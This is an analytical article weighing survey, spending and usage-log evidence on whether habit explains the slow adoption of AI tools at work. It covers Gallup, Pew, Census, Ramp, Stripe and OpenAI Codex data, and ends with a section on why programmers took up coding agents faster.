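A February 2026 Gallup survey of 23,717 US employees came closest to testing the habit claim directly. Gallup asked employees who had AI available at work but rarely or never used it what kept them from using it more. Here, "non-users" use AI at work once a year at most, and "infrequent users" use it a few times a month or a few times a year.

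| Reason | Non-users | Infrequent users |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep working the way they do now | 46% | 36% |
| Concerned about data privacy, security or compliance | 43% | 38% |
| Ethically opposed to using AI | 43% | 25% |
| Don't believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% |

*‘I don’t need help’* (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press report on the same survey, gives two more reasons. About a quarter of the non-users had used AI at work and not found it helpful, and about two in ten did not feel prepared to use it well. Jones at Semafor also lists the fear of being replaced, which O'Brien and Sanders report was less common.

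This appears to be strong evidence for Altman's claim. The most common answer among non-users closely matches his remark about the economy's inertia. The company that ran the survey had no stake in his argument, and its sample was very large.

The lead is narrow, though, and people evidently gave several answers each. The four reasons in the table add up to 171% among non-users, and the two others bring the total to more than 210%, so non-users named more than two reasons on average. The 46% therefore can't mean that habit alone explains nearly half of non-use. Those who prefer their current way may also think that AI is unethical or useless for their job, which would be enough to explain their preference. The totals don't show how many of them gave a second reason.

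The group of non-users who have access to AI but prefer their current way of working is also small. In February, 41% of employees said their employer had introduced AI. Even among staff with access who manage nobody, 46% used AI every week, so at most 54% could have been non-users. Of the non-users with access, 46% prefer their current way of working. Multiplying the 41%, 54% and 46% gives at most about one US worker in ten. Far more employees said their employer hadn't introduced AI, or didn't know whether it had.

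Non-users differ most from infrequent users in their ethical opposition, which is 18 percentage points more common among non-users, and their doubt about usefulness, which is 17 points more common. A preference for the current way of doing things is 10 points more common among non-users, and concern about privacy only five. Because preferring the current way is common in both groups, it would better explain shallow use, such as Altman's own use of Codex, than non-use.

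Gallup published no comparable figures for frequent users, so nobody can say how much any of these concerns keeps people away from AI. If 38% of frequent users also worry about privacy, the worry isn't stopping them. Someone might also prefer their old way of working but use AI every day because their boss expects it.

### What "I prefer my current way" can mean

An employee who chooses this answer may be acting out of habit, or she may have tried the AI and decided it wasn't worth using, perhaps because checking its figures took as long as producing them. The answer may also be a polite way to avoid saying that she dislikes the technology, fears for her job, or doesn't know how to use it.

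Polite refusal is probably the least important of the three. Gallup's respondents filled in a web form, so they had no interviewer to impress. Among non-users, 43% said they were ethically opposed to AI, and people willing to say that have little need for a polite excuse.

Habit and judgment are much harder to separate. Thuy Pisone, a contract administrator in Maryland, told the Associated Press that she uses AI every week for mundane tasks. Colleagues had told her it could also make her PowerPoint slides, but she prefers to make her own because, she said, "it took me time to hone up my skill." She may make better slides than the AI does, and she may enjoy making them, though a strict economist would say that the time she spent learning is no reason to continue, since it is gone whatever she does now. She has certainly considered the alternative, and she uses AI for other tasks.

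Elizabeth Bloch, a lawyer in Baton Rouge, uses ChatGPT to make her letters and emails more diplomatic, but has found that AI invents things when she tries it for legal research, even when the tool was built for lawyers. On a survey she might well say that she prefers to do her research the old way, but her reason is a defect in the product. Two people can't represent the 23,717 surveyed, but if they stopped using AI for their other tasks, both would be indistinguishable from the rest of the 46%.

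A deeper problem is that asking people about their habits makes them weigh the alternatives. Someone who has never thought about why he ignores the AI button has to come up with a reason on the spot, and privacy is a respectable one. The true share of people who ignore AI out of habit could therefore be higher than 46% as well as lower.

Gallup could narrow this down with the answers it already has by counting how many people chose the current way and nothing else. It could also ask whether they had tried AI on the task and how the result compared. Someone who found AI better and stopped using it anyway would be a clear case of what Altman describes, while someone who never tried it might be acting out of habit or might not have time to experiment.

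In its February survey of the general public, Pew gave the 2,502 people who don't use chatbots a different list of five possible reasons for not using them and had them rate each one separately. The list didn't include contentment with one's current way of doing things, so the results can't confirm Gallup's leading answer.

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason | Not a reason |
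|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 23% | 16% |
| Concerned about use of personal information | 54% | 24% | 20% |
| Don't trust them to be accurate | 45% | 30% | 23% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% | 44% |
| Others would judge me | 3% | 11% | 85% |

"Not interested" is as ambiguous as "I prefer my current way." People who have no use for the product and people who could use it but won't change their habits could both choose it. The other answers are more informative. Not knowing how to use the product is a barrier to switching, but fewer than a third of non-users call it a major reason, so training alone would probably win over only a minority of them. Forty-five percent cite accuracy as a major reason, which is a complaint about the product whether or not they have tested it.

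Sixty-seven percent of non-users say they are unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, including 40% who say "not at all likely." Another 16% say they are somewhat likely to. People often predict their own behavior badly, however, and many of today's users might have said in 2023 that they were unlikely to use one.

### Do managers make the difference?

Gallup's own explanation emphasizes managers more than individual employees. In February 2026, among employees whose organizations offer AI, 78% of those who strongly agreed that their manager actively supports its use were frequent users, compared with 44% of those who did not strongly agree. Kemp reports a similar difference for people who strongly agreed that AI fits well with the systems they already use at work (88% against 55%), and smaller ones for employers that encourage experiments (72% against 44%) or have clear policies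 (68% against 47%).

If these differences were causal, they would count against the habit claim. They would mean that most people take up AI once it fits their work and their manager backs it, and that the obstacles are slow reorganization and clumsy products. There would also be a lot of room for improvement, since only 36% of employees at organizations with AI strongly agreed in May that their manager supports its use, and in August only 26% of all employees said their employer had told them of a clear plan for it.

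A survey taken at one moment can't establish Gallup's claim that managers' support is "the strongest driver" of adoption. A manager whose team already uses AI heavily has good reason to support it, and people who use a tool daily are more likely to notice that their manager approves. The type of job may also affect both support and use, since programmers tend to have managers who like AI but would use it even under a manager who didn't. Some people also tick "strongly agree" more readily than others, and an enthusiast may rate the manager, the software and the policy all highly. This would help explain why the four comparisons look so alike.

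Gallup's researchers acknowledge the problem elsewhere. Kemp found that people who use AI for more purposes report larger gains, but he warned that people who see more value in AI may look for more ways to use it. *Employee Engagement Remains Flat as AI Adoption Accelerates* similarly notes that technology and finance companies, which adopt AI early, differ from other employers in many ways. Jones (2026) reports in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* that AI users are more likely to hold good jobs already. A better job may come with a more supportive manager and tasks that suit AI.

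Managers' support rose four points between the first and second quarters of 2026, and regular use rose two points. That fits Gallup's explanation, but nearly everything to do with AI was rising that spring. To find out whether support causes use, researchers would have to randomly choose which teams receive it.

### Distrust

Americans have taken up chatbots, but many are wary of AI. In Pew's survey, 40% expect it to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 16% expect a positive one. The survey also found that 63% think AI is advancing too quickly, compared with 2% who think it is advancing too slowly, and that 71% think it will make their personal information less secure.

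TechSpot's report on the Altman interview said that use and distrust of AI have risen together, which is only partly right. Between August 2024 and February 2026, chatbot use rose from 33% to 49%, but the share with little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly stayed at 59%. The share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 62% to 67%. That rise may have more to do with politics than with AI, since the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican during this period, and distrust fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans but rose 20 points, to 74%, among Democrats.

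Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, found that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year before. When Gallup separately asked in February whether AI or automation was likely to eliminate their job within five years, 18% of all employees said it was, compared with 23% of those whose employers had adopted AI. That difference is the opposite of what one would expect if fear kept people from AI altogether.

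Distrust probably doesn't explain who stays away from chatbots, because many users are distrustful too. In Pew's figures, 51% of adults are non-users, and 71% of adults think AI will make their information less secure. Even if every non-user thought so, the remaining 20 points would have to be users, so at least four in ten users share the worry.

Party differences give another rough test of whether distrust reduces adoption. Democrats are now 12 points more likely than Republicans to distrust AI companies, a gap that hardly existed two years earlier, yet 50% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans use chatbots. If distrust strongly affected adoption, those usage rates should have begun to diverge. Distrust may have more effect on how often people use chatbots. Women are more pessimistic than men about AI and almost as likely to use a chatbot, but 20% of women use one daily, compared with 27%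 of men. Differences in their jobs could also explain that gap.

How people feel about AI is evidently a poor guide to whether they use it. Adults under 30 use chatbots the most but are also the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society, with 48% expecting harm. Across income groups, however, use and optimism go together. Sixty-six percent of higher-income adults use chatbots, and more of them expect AI to benefit them personally than to harm them. Lower-income adults use chatbots less and expect more harm than good.

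Many people use chatbots for sensitive matters even though they distrust the technology. Pew found that 42% of chatbot users ask for medical advice and 20% for emotional support, while 27% use chatbots to get news. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) likewise found high levels of concern alongside regular use, including for questions about health and household budgets. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that this share has risen since 2025, although 57% of those who get news this way say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes.

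Distrust is therefore a weak explanation for the overall pace of adoption, though 43% of workers who don't use AI on the job say they object to it on principle. Some people who already use AI worry that they rely on it too much, the reverse of the problem Altman describes. In the Elon survey, 39% of users said they were becoming too dependent on AI for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 51% felt at least some of the time that they were being lazy or taking easy shortcuts.

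## What companies report using and what they buy

Only data from companies can test Altman's forecast that many software businesses would soon lose their customers. Business surveys show how many firms use AI, and payment records give some idea of whether those firms have stopped paying their old suppliers.

### The Census survey

The largest survey to measure AI use by American firms is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the US Census Bureau publishes every two weeks. Each business reports whether it used AI "in any of its business functions" in the last two weeks. The person filling in the form must decide whether one clerk using ChatGPT counts.

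In mid-November 2025, 17.3% of firms reported using AI. By early October 2026 the share had risen by more than two-fifths, to 24.6%, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running chart of the series by the consultancy Kent Applied. An executive order then required the Census Bureau to change its wording. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the Bureau now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and adds that this used to be called AI. The first two results under the new wording were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the change doesn't seem to have confused many people.

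An earlier change to the question had a much larger effect. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) recounts that until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services," and that the share on that question rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The broader question that replaced it immediately produced a figure of 17% to 18%. The rewording added about as much as the next 11 months of real growth, so comparing 3.7% with 25% exaggerates the trend. The broader question is still better for judging Altman's claim, because the old wording left out simple office tasks such as drafting emails.

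*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 10% of firms responded to the survey during the winter of 2025–26. That still came to about 117,000 replies, but the firms that answer may differ from those that don't.

Large firms use AI most. In Willison's averages of the six surveys to early October, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using it, compared with between 21% and 24% in every size group below 50 employees. A year earlier, a widely shared chart from the investment company Apollo appeared to show AI use falling among the largest firms. But on the new question, the share of these firms reporting AI use rose from around 30% in February to around 40% in October.

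AI use also varies by industry. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of firms using AI in early May at 39.7% in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail.

Firms predicted their own behavior much better than Altman did. In the winter of 2025–26, their answers implied that 22% would be using AI within six months, and in July the actual share was between 21.5% and 21.8%. A Federal Reserve (2026) note found that expected and actual use also matched in the first half of 2025. If inertia regularly kept firms from doing what they intended, adoption should have fallen short of their plans. The totals could hide some failures, because firms that hadn't planned to use AI may have replaced those that gave up, and managers may allow for their own slowness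 when they answer. But over half of US firms had no plan to use AI in the next six months, so most non-users didn't intend to start in that period.

### Why firms say they don't use it

The Census Bureau asked those firms for their reasons. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* analyzes the replies from North Carolina, which is close to the national average on the survey's other measures. Of the firms there with no plans to use AI, 63% said it was not applicable to their business. Firms also cited lack of knowledge (22%), privacy or security (22%), immature technology (13%), expense (7%) and a shortage of skilled staff (6%).

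Cost is evidently a small obstacle for these firms, perhaps because they can try a chatbot for free. "Not applicable" is as ambiguous as the "not interested" of Pew's respondents. A chatbot can't repair a roof, but a roofing company could use one to write quotes and chase unpaid invoices, and its owner may never have considered that. Firms gave similar answers in the UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, most often saying they had identified no need for AI or lacked the skills to use it, though ethical concerns weighed more heavily with the firms that mentioned them.

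### Europe

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20% of EU enterprises with at least 10 employees used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, as The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports. Most of the growth came after 2023. The share was 8.1% that year, according to Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), and 13.5% in 2024, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025).

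The share varied widely between countries; it was 42% in Denmark and 5.2% in Romania. Most of that gap presumably comes from something other than managers' resistance to change, such as the kinds of business each country has, its wages, or how much of its office work was already done on computers.

### One economy, three percentages

Suppose a town has 10 firms and 100 workers. An insurer employs 55 of them, and nine cafés employ five each. The insurer has installed AI, and 20 of its employees use it. Five café employees write menus with ChatGPT on their own phones, without the owners knowing.

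A survey of firms finds that 10% use AI. Weighting each firm by its number of employees raises the figure to 55%, because the insurer employs 55 of the 100 workers, including 35 who never use AI. A survey of workers finds that 25% use it. All three figures are correct, so articles about the town could differ depending on which one they cite.

The real figures vary for the same reasons. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives both ways of counting firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census survey with a survey of individuals. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia.

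| What the survey counts | Share using AI | Period |
|---|---|---|
| US firms, each counted once | 18% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| US firms, weighted by number of employees | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| US workers who use generative AI for work | About 41% | November 2025 |
| Firms in four countries, according to their executives | 69% | Published February 2026 |

Unlike in the town, the workers' figure is higher than the weighted figure for firms, partly because staff use AI without the company deciding to, as the café employees did. The executives' figure is the highest, probably because their firms are larger than the typical American employer and because an executive can count any use by anyone at the firm.

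AI use is shallow on all these measures. More than two-thirds of the executives use AI regularly, but they average only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten saw no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. In the Census survey, 57% of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing.

### What companies pay for

Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense-management software, publishes an index of the share of its customers that pay for AI. The index draws on the spending of more than 70,000 US businesses, according to Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 56.8% of these businesses paid for AI in October 2026.

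That is more than double the Census figure, even though paying for AI is in one respect a stricter test than using it. The main reason is probably that companies willing to give their expenses to a young finance-software firm are more open to new software than the average employer. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of "all businesses" pay for AI, but the index covers only businesses that use Ramp. It does warn that the index misses free tools and AI features inside other software.

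Ramp also has a commercial interest, because it earns money when companies spend through it and its research advertises the company. It has written that the share of businesses using AI is "rapidly approaching 100%," which neither its own index nor Census data supports. But Kharazian, its lead economist, has spent months reporting bad news for AI companies, so the figures are not simply promotion.

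Ramp's spending figures are more informative than the adoption rate. The median firm spends $16.32 per employee per month on AI. Among the top 1% of spenders, the median is about $10,200, and these firms account for 80% of what Ramp's business customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of them are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department.

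So most paying firms have barely started, while a few have put AI at the center of their work. One would expect this if the product were excellent for programming and mediocre elsewhere, as Altman told Collison in April. Habit explains it less well, unless programmers are unusually free of habit. Customer service's share of the assigned spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, which suggests that a department outside engineering can also adopt AI quickly once it finds a use for it. Spending understates the growth in use because prices are falling. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) puts the fall at 41% between March and the end of the summer.

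Companies have been quick to take on new AI suppliers, too. The share of Ramp's customers paying Anthropic quadrupled to 34.4% in the year to April 2026, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026). Axios reported that OpenAI's share was 32.3%. Much of this change came from companies adding a supplier rather than replacing one. In October, 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, but only 56.8% paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% must have paid both.

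Even so, buyers at these companies changed what they bought within months. An AI subscription is easy to add or cancel, and the supplier usually holds little of the customer's data. If the same companies are slow to replace their accounting software, the difficulty of switching is a more likely reason than their employees' temperament.

JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses*, which uses the bank's payment records, found that 10% of the new small firms in its 2025 cohort had paid for AI within six months. An older cohort took more than six years to reach that level, though the comparison exaggerates the difference because several of those years passed before ChatGPT existed. Yotzov and colleagues also find more AI use at younger firms. But new firms lack old routines, contracts and data, so their faster adoption doesn't show which of the three slows older firms.

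Companies still use most of the AI they pay for during the working week. Kharazian's *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (2026) reports that Sunday's share of weekly business use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card payments. He concludes that employees start and supervise most of the work that AI does. That seems right, though the fall could also mean that AI has spread from programmers who work at weekends to offices that close for the weekend.

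### Did customers leave their software suppliers?

Investors briefly believed what Altman had believed in 2023. By early February 2026, shares in business software companies had lost nearly $1 trillion in value because investors feared that AI would take their customers. Including the following weeks, the loss may have reached $2 trillion. Traders called it the "SaaSpocalypse," after SaaS (software as a service), which customers rent by subscription. *The SaaSpocalypse was more like a RenaiSaaS* (Tedeschi, 2026) reports that the shares had returned to roughly their earlier level by September.

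In *Introducing the Stripe AI Index*, Tedeschi (2026), who works at Stripe, tracks customer payments to about 72,000 software businesses that don't sell AI as their main product. These payments rose 33% in the year to November 8, 2026, according to the index, while payments to AI companies rose 103%. Payments to the typical company rose less, by 15% for conventional software and 41% for AI.

Customers have therefore not abandoned conventional software, and Altman is right that his forecast failed. The figures fit his explanation less well. If customers had stayed only because they keep buying from the same company, payments would probably have stayed about level. They rose by a third, which requires new customers, more spending by existing ones, or higher prices. Higher prices would support Altman's explanation most, because a supplier can charge more when its customers won't leave. Stripe's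 totals don't separate these three causes, and they omit payments that go through other processors, including any large contracts paid by bank transfer.

The Census survey has a more direct question about replacement. Among US firms that used AI, 16.1% said it had replaced existing software or equipment in the previous six months, compared with 10.1% that said it had replaced a task done by an employee. Since about 18% of firms used AI, roughly 3% of all firms had replaced software or equipment with it. That is far from the upheaval Altman expected, but it isn't negligible for half a year. The survey doesn't show whether firms replaced major systems, such as their main database, or minor programs.

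Many customers could adopt AI without changing suppliers, because their existing suppliers began to sell it. PYMNTS's *SaaS Cashes In on Its Own Apocalypse* (2026) describes how the software companies Atlassian, Datadog and ServiceNow turned AI into a product of their own. Google added its Gemini chatbot to its office programs by default and slightly raised the price of the package, while Microsoft charged $30 a month for the version of Copilot that works inside Office, as The Information reported. A company that renews with Microsoft and adds Copilot would count as an example of inertia under Altman's phrase, because it is still buying from the same supplier, but it has also adopted AI.

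YouGov's *Will AI replace traditional software tools for small businesses in the UK?* found that 80% of small and medium-sized firms using conventional software were happy with it. Fifty-four percent of decision makers did not expect AI to replace such software within three years, while 30% did. Satisfaction readily explains why a customer would stay, though satisfied customers may not have looked closely at alternatives.

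The strongest evidence for Altman's claim would be companies that were free to switch to a better and cheaper AI product but renewed with their old supplier anyway. Renewal rates alone wouldn't be enough, because customers also renew when they have no good alternative. Evidence against the claim would be customers leaving in large numbers as soon as a real substitute appeared, or staying mainly with suppliers that had added good AI of their own. The growth at conventional software companies and the spread of add-ons are some evidence against the claim, but neither is conclusive.

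### What slows a firm that wants to change

Suppose a company with 200 employees has kept its customer records in the same program for 10 years. A new firm offers an AI version for half the price, and everyone who sees the demonstration wants it.

Suppose a company's contract with its current supplier has 14 months to run, so switching now means paying twice. Someone has to move 10 years of records and rebuild the links to the accounting and email systems. The security team wants to know where the customers' data will go and who can read it, and the sales staff will be slower for a few weeks while they learn the new system. A manager who weighs all this and renews for another year is making a deliberate choice, whereas approving the renewal notice without looking at anything else would be habit.

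Each of these obstacles should produce a different pattern. If contracts were the main obstacle, customers would leave in clusters as their terms ended. A three-year contract signed just before GPT-4 came out had already expired by the spring of 2026, so old contracts explain less and less of why customers stay. If the main obstacle were moving the data, switching should get easier as AI agents take over that work. Altman told Collison that switching had already become easier for coding tools. Security review surely delays many purchases, but it can't be decisive everywhere, since banks and insurers guard some of the most sensitive data and use AI far more than the average firm.

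Redesigning the work takes longest, as factory owners found when they replaced steam with electricity. Kristina McElheran, who studies how firms adopt technology, told MIT Sloan that inertia and adjustment costs may be the biggest barriers to adopting AI, and that both exist for good reasons. When a firm changes one part of a system, the other parts have to keep pace or "things start to come unglued." For example, if AI lets the sales team write twice as many offers, the lawyer who approves them can't keep up, and the firm gains little until it also changes the approval rules.

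Among the North Carolina businesses that use AI, 63% had made no operational changes to support it, 16% had developed new workflows, and 16% had trained their staff. Some of the firms that made no changes may not need any, because they use AI only for small tasks such as polishing a newsletter. The survey doesn't show whether the others kept their old procedures because nobody questioned them or because changing them would take too long.

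## Usage records from the AI companies

Surveys depend on people's memory and on what they think counts as AI. Chatbot companies log every session, which avoids both problems. But each company chooses which figures to publish and has no record of people who never open its product.

### What a weekly user is

OpenAI gave its latest count at its developer conference on September 29, 2026. Its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) refers to "our collective 1.2B weekly users." The company had reported more than 900 million in late February and more than a billion active users in July, so the 900 million that The AI Corner cited in its account of the Senra interview was already out of date.

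A person needs to use ChatGPT only once in seven days to count as a weekly user. There are also fewer people than users because of how OpenAI has counted them. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) describes the method, based on a footnote in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study that OpenAI researchers and academics published in September 2025. OpenAI counted accounts for people who logged in and browser cookies for people who didn't. Someone with separate work and home accounts who also asks a question on a phone without logging in would count three times. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of the 1.2 billion users are duplicates, or whether the company still counts this way.

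Duplicates matter less for the trend. ChatGPT had just over 700 million weekly users at the end of July 2025, so the count rose by about 70% in 14 months. Unless each person began using many more accounts and devices, most of that growth came from more people using ChatGPT.

OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 but got there about seven months late, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). Reluctant users may explain the delay, but so may stronger competition from rivals, which an AFP report carried by CTV News mentions. When someone leaves ChatGPT for Claude or Gemini, OpenAI loses a user even though that person was willing to change tools.

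OpenAI also has an interest in reporting a large number of users, because it sells advertising. Its post *A milestone in expanding access to AI* cites more than a billion weekly users while describing how quickly its advertising business is growing. Radar Digital found no proof that OpenAI had manipulated the count.

Paying for ChatGPT is stronger evidence of changed behavior than visiting it weekly. In early December OpenAI said that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers, or about one for every 12 weekly users. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, warns against comparing this with the 50 million that OpenAI reported in February, because the earlier figure left out business plans. The type of plan also matters for judging behavior, since a person who pays with her own money evidently values the product, while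 an employee with a business subscription may never have asked for it.

### Asking and delegating

*How People Use ChatGPT* examined what people use the chatbot for, which a weekly count doesn't show. It found that nearly half of all prompts were "asking," a larger share than "doing," where the user wants the chatbot to produce something. Much of the use was for looking up information, learning, writing and practical guidance. Someone who asks ChatGPT how long to boil an egg, for example, is using it in place of a web search but still cooks the egg the same way.

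Using agents requires a bigger change, because the user has to hand over a piece of work and check it afterwards. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's logs up to June 11, 2026 to study who had made that change. It compared people with personal accounts, people with business accounts, and OpenAI's own staff. Automated classifiers sorted the requests by type so the researchers didn't have to read anyone's messages.

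| | Personal accounts | Business accounts | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of active users who had used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Nearly all |
| Codex's share of the output from Codex and ChatGPT combined | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |

The researchers measured output in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Among personal accounts, fewer than one user in 100 used Codex, but Codex produced about a sixth of all the output. The average Codex user therefore got at least 20 times as much output from Codex as the average user got from ChatGPT.

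Token counts overstate the gap in useful work, because an agent can write thousands of tokens while correcting its own mistakes. But the gap is large enough that an average for all users describes hardly anyone. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the top 1% of daily Codex users inside OpenAI regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a single day by running several agents at once.

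OpenAI also published figures on how much work people hand over in one request. In May 2026, 80.6% of individual Codex users made at least one request for something that would take an experienced person more than 30 minutes. The share was 70.2% for tasks of more than an hour and 25.6% for tasks of more than eight hours.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. An AI model estimated the times, and Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) notes that the sample covered only people who let OpenAI train on their queries. A user needed only one long request in a month to be counted. Axios describes the 70.2% as users whose request would "save" more than an hour of work, but OpenAI measured the size of the task requested, so a request could count even if the result was unusable and saved no time.

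OpenAI said in July 2026 that people use its technology "more deeply" as they gain confidence in it, but it would have to follow the same users over time to establish that. The share of individual users who requested an agent task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of the year, which seems to support the claim. However, the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, so at least four-fifths of the users in June were not active in the first week of January. Newcomers may have arrived with bigger tasks. The models had also improved, and people may have begun asking for more because they could get more.

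### Lawyers and recruiters at OpenAI

OpenAI's own staff come closer to such a test, because many of the same people had access to both products throughout. Codex came out in April 2025, but staff mostly kept using ChatGPT at first, and through August the average employee generated less than 10% of their tokens with Codex. By December, the average engineer had moved most of their use to Codex. Lawyers, finance staff and recruiters followed around April 2026, and once they started, they switched much faster than the engineers had. By June, the average lawyer or recruiter generated more than 85% of their output with Codex.

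Codex began as a tool that people operated by typing commands into a text window, so recruiters had little reason to use it. That could explain the slow start better than habit does. OpenAI later released desktop apps and an update aimed at office work. The lawyers switched from ChatGPT within months of Codex becoming useful to them, and they should have taken longer if habit had tied them to ChatGPT.

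OpenAI's employees switched under unusually good conditions, though. Johnston and colleagues point out that the company doesn't limit how much AI its employees use, that coworkers share tips and training, and that management wants employees to use AI. The logs also don't show why anyone switched. A lawyer may have switched because she found Codex better, or because she noticed that everyone above her used it and that OpenAI was about to publish a paper on the subject.

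A more serious limitation is that the measure only shows which of OpenAI's two products the staff use when they use AI. It leaves out everything they do without AI, such as any email they still answer by hand. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, adds that every figure in the study comes from OpenAI. All six of the study's authors list the company as an affiliation, two of them as paid contractors.

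Johnston and colleagues argue from the differences between the three groups that adoption depends on more than what the model can do. Otherwise, use should look similar wherever the same model is available. They argue that it also depends on whether the agent can reach the relevant files, what managers expect, what skills people have, and who reviews the results. They present OpenAI as a preview of what work may look like elsewhere once these obstacles are gone. *From Asking to Doing*, a summary from Wharton Human-AI Research, which one of the authors helps direct, goes further and concludes that adoption depends less on the technology than on how well an organization is set up to support it.

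The first step of this argument is sound, but the comparison doesn't support the second. Personal accounts belong to students, pensioners and people looking for recipes, most of whom have no eight-hour task to hand over, while business accounts belong to people at work, probably including many programmers. The three groups would differ in their use of Codex even if every organization supported it equally well. Separating the effect of need from the effect of support would require comparing people with the same job at different companies.

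The argument counts against reading Altman's remark as a claim about people's temperament. Customers with business accounts use Codex far more than people with personal accounts do, and OpenAI's staff use it more still. Something other than temperament produces most of that difference, unless business users are much less set in their ways than personal users.

### How fast Codex spread outside the company

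Fortune (2026) reported that Codex had 1.6 million weekly users in early March 2026, more than triple the number before OpenAI released a new model for it a month earlier. By June it had more than 5 million. Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reported that Codex and ChatGPT Work, another OpenAI product for work tasks, had more than 35 million between them at the end of September. The September figure isn't comparable with the earlier ones because it covers two products.

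The jump in February, after a better model came out, is evidence against the habit claim. But OpenAI also launched its Mac app that month, and Johnston and colleagues' timeline places the opening of Codex to people on free and cheap plans alongside that launch. Because the product got better, cheaper and easier to install at nearly the same time, any of the three changes may have brought people in.

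Even after this growth, the 35 million people who use agents equal only about 3% of the number who use ChatGPT in a week. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), the company's last separate count of office workers, puts "knowledge workers" at about 20% of Codex users in early June. That is roughly a million people, or one for every thousand weekly users of ChatGPT. The company stresses how fast this group is growing. Its June study found that the number of people using Codex for something other than programming had grown 137-fold among personal accounts and 189-fold among business accounts since August 2025, though such multiples are easy to reach from a tiny base.

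The usage records bear on how much Altman could have learned from his own case. Less than three months before the interview, about a million people used Codex mainly for the kind of office work he was talking about. Altman, who uses it for some of his chores and feels guilty about the rest, was far ahead of nearly everyone. Most of the other billion people had probably never seen an agent sort email, so they hadn't refused to let one sort theirs.

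### Why programmers changed faster

Altman's claim that user behavior is hard to change fits programmers least well. Many of them had written code by hand for decades, and a large number began giving that work to AI agents within about a year.

The best evidence for this comes from outside the AI companies. Coding agents often leave a signature in the projects they work on, for example by listing themselves as co-author of a change. For *Agentic Much?*, Robbes and colleagues (2026) searched for these signatures in 128,018 projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They estimated that 22% to 29% of the projects had adopted coding agents, which had become widely available only in the first half of 2025. They found adoption in mature projects, in established organizations and across many programming languages.

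In June the same team looked at new projects and concluded in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) that agents were "already ubiquitous" in the sample and had written a large proportion of the projects almost entirely. *Agentic Very Much* (2026), a post on a blog for Codex users, reports that adoption was more than twice as high as in the first study. Some of that increase comes from the choice of sample, since a new project has no established way of working to change. But both studies miss agents that leave no signature, so the true shares are probably higher.

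Part of the explanation is that programmers can check AI's output, which Johnston and colleagues describe as comparatively easy to verify in software. A programmer can run the code, and automatic tests will show within minutes whether it still does what it did before. If it doesn't, she can restore the previous version without anyone else knowing. Someone who emails an annoyed customer has no such test and finds out whether the email was any good only when the customer replies, when it is too late to take it back.

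The agent also has more of the information it needs when it works on a program than when it answers email. It can read most of what it needs to know about a program in the program's files, but much of what goes into an email reply is in the sender's head, such as who is touchy, what was agreed over lunch, and which requests to ignore. Altman complained to Senra about this lack of context.

The first version of Codex also ran in the same kind of text window where many programmers already spent their day, so they could use it by typing a request where they would otherwise have typed a command. Altman, by contrast, described office workers as straddling two worlds and unsure which to use for what.

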